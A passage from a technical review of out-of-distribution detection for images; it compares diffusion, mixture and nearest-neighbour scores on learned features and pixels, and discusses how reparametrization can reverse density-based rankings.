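Replacing the encoder changes the likelihood's AUROC by as much as 0.31, while replacing only the score changes it by less than 0.03. The reversed ranking returns with MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The likelihood of MAE features had an AUROC of 0.414 on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

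When the diffusion model also used category labels, its average on the ViT classifier rose to 0.964, about the same as the 0.962 of ViM, the best competing method. Without labels, its likelihood averaged only 0.817 to 0.832 on three convolutional encoders, below nearest neighbours on all three. Ding and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model may be too small for these encoders' longer vectors.

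They also found that models that fit DINOv2 features better were better at detecting OOD images. The 2025 critique of generative detectors found the opposite for a mixture model on ResNet-50 features. The results are compatible because the experiments used different encoders, density models and OOD sets, but neither supports a general rule that a better fit helps or hurts.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) trains a variational diffusion model, which learns its own schedule for adding noise, on ResNet-18 features and fits simpler densities to the same features. Near OOD sets resemble the ID set more closely than far ones do. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, CIFAR-100 is near and SVHN is far.

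| ID and OOD sets | Gaussian mixture | Single Gaussian | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.629 | 0.692 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.648 | 0.754 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.649 | 0.709 | 0.522 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.658 | 0.772 | 0.638 | 0.932 |

The diffusion likelihood reached 0.933 on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, the pair on which pixel likelihoods fail badly. On ImageNet-200, it was close to chance for the near sets. Järve and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or trained too briefly.

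The mixture's results are the most relevant here, and they are poor. The mixture did worse than a single Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix in all four rows, so good features are not enough to make an ordinary mixture a good detector. GMMSeg's better results may depend on training the features to suit its mixtures.

### Pixel patches without a density

Unlike these studies, *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) uses pixel patches and does not model their density. Its patches measure 64 by 64 pixels, 64 times the area of an 8 by 8 patch.

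A variational autoencoder produces two kinds of imitation patch: reconstructions of real ones, which tend to be blurred, and new ones made from random numbers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real patches from both kinds of imitation. At test time, the discriminator alone scores 64 patches from one image, and the average of those scores is the image's score. Each layer of the discriminator rescales its values by their mean and standard deviation over those patches, so each patch's score depends on the others from the same image.

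Caetano and colleagues used ImageNet-1K as the ID set and three of the OOD sets that Ding and colleagues used, although the exact images may differ. The two likelihood columns are for label-free diffusion models.

| OOD set | DisCoPatch | Likelihood, ViT | Likelihood, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Textures | 0.964 | 0.943 | 0.933 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.944 | 0.960 | 0.941 |

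Neither learned features nor pixels have a clear advantage, so learned features are not the only way to avoid the failures of pixel likelihood. A discriminator trained on imitations resembles a likelihood ratio, with the imitations serving as the reference. It also responds strongly to fine detail, so some of its success could come from differences in how the datasets were photographed or compressed rather than from what the pictures show.

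### Changing the coordinates can reverse the ranking

Järve and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to justify detecting OOD inputs by their likelihood. They prove that if the OOD density is uniform, the likelihood ratio depends only on the ID density, so flagging inputs with low ID density gives the best possible AUROC.

But a source that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general objection on this dependence. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), the density becomes, in one dimension,

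p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Where f spreads points apart the density falls, and where f pushes them together it rises.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The point x = 0.9 has density 1.8 and x = 0.1 has density 0.2, so a density rule would flag 0.1 first. If we record x² instead of x, we divide the density by the derivative, 2x, and get 1 everywhere, so the rule cannot rank the points. If we record x⁴, the derivative is 4x³ and the density becomes 1/(2x²). The point at x = 0.9 now has density 0.62 and the point at x = 0.1 has density 50, so the ranking has reversed.

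The transformations in this example lose no information, since x can be recovered exactly from x⁴. The density is correct in all three cases, so more training data or a better model would not help. A typicality test would also fail on x², because every point has the same density there.

The same construction works in any number of dimensions. For almost any desired score s(x), one can stretch the last coordinate by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point and leave the others unchanged. This divides the density p(x) by that factor, so the new density is s(x). Only a nonlinear change of coordinates can alter the points' ranking by density, because a linear one divides every density by the same number.

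Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, in two or more dimensions, an invertible change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A network that maps images to a standard Gaussian can therefore place a given image near the centre or far from it, and the shape of the distribution does not determine which. This applies even to features that contain only meaningful information about the image.

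The objection does not apply to likelihood ratios, just as a nonlinear brightness scale does not affect them, but computing them requires a reference density for the OOD images.

### Does a fixed representation settle the matter?

One can reply that a working detector uses a single representation and doesn't switch from x to x⁴ between training and use. Its ranking in the chosen coordinates only has to separate the images that users care about, even if other coordinates would give a different ranking. Järve and colleagues take roughly this view when they conclude that density is not inherently flawed but depends on the space.

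*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) gives some mathematical support for this. It shows that the peak of a density over a network's parameters stays in the same place if one transforms the measure of distance along with the coordinates. In the example, this means recording x⁴ but still measuring lengths on the original scale of x. The density is then 2x again, and the ranking is unchanged. But someone must still decide which scale is the original one, and that decision determines the ranking.

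The reply justifies using a detector that has passed good tests, but it does not show that low density itself indicates unfamiliarity. A network that computes features changes the coordinates nonlinearly and discards information. If likelihood works on its features but not on pixels, that is because the network has arranged images in a useful way. The results of Ding and colleagues fit this reading. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, nearest neighbours, which do not explicitly estimate density, had a higher average AUROC than the label-free likelihood on seven of their nine encoders.

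The density model still matters once the features are fixed. On the same CIFAR-10 features, the diffusion likelihood beat the mixture by more than 0.2 in AUROC. A poor density model can therefore give poor detection with good features, but even a perfect one cannot compensate for features that place unfamiliar images in dense regions.

It is also unclear how to choose the representation in advance. Le Lan and Dinh argue that this requires prior knowledge, for instance about the anomalies one expects. Picking DINOv2 over MAE because of its results on OOD sets uses such knowledge, so the choice may not carry over to a different kind of unfamiliar image.

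### What features leave out

If an encoder gives two images the same vector, any score computed from that vector is the same for both. Something close to this happened when Ding and colleagues tested microscope images of tissue. With DINO, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, the likelihood detected tumours with an AUROC of only 0.613. Nearest neighbours and the residual score did no better, at 0.608 and 0.611, so the density was not the cause of the poor result. With Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, the likelihood reached 0.894.

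There is a similar loss on corrupted photographs. Caetano and colleagues compared detectors on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures damaged by noise, blur and other corruptions. Eight detectors based on the features or outputs of large networks scored between 0.705 and 0.919. DisCoPatch, which works directly on pixels, scored 0.972 in the main results, although the paper's abstract gives 0.955. Training a network to recognise objects can make it less sensitive to mild damage, since it should still classify a slightly blurred horse as a horse.

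Training is often designed to encourage this. For example, GMMSeg was trained on images with random colour changes, which teach a network to produce similar features for pictures in different light. A detector built on such features might miss a fogged lens because the fog hardly changes them. A zero-mean pixel mixture also misses it, but because fading an image raises its likelihood.

Shrinking an image before it enters the network can also remove fine detail. MVTec photographs are up to 1,024 pixels wide, and PaDiM shrinks them to 256. In the largest photographs, a scratch one pixel wide becomes a quarter of a pixel wide, so its contrast drops to about a quarter. A mixture model of 8 by 8 pixel patches could score the photograph at full size, where noise or a fine scratch may still be clearly visible. Running it alongside a feature-based detector might therefore catch more kinds of change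 than either alone, though none of these studies tried the combination.
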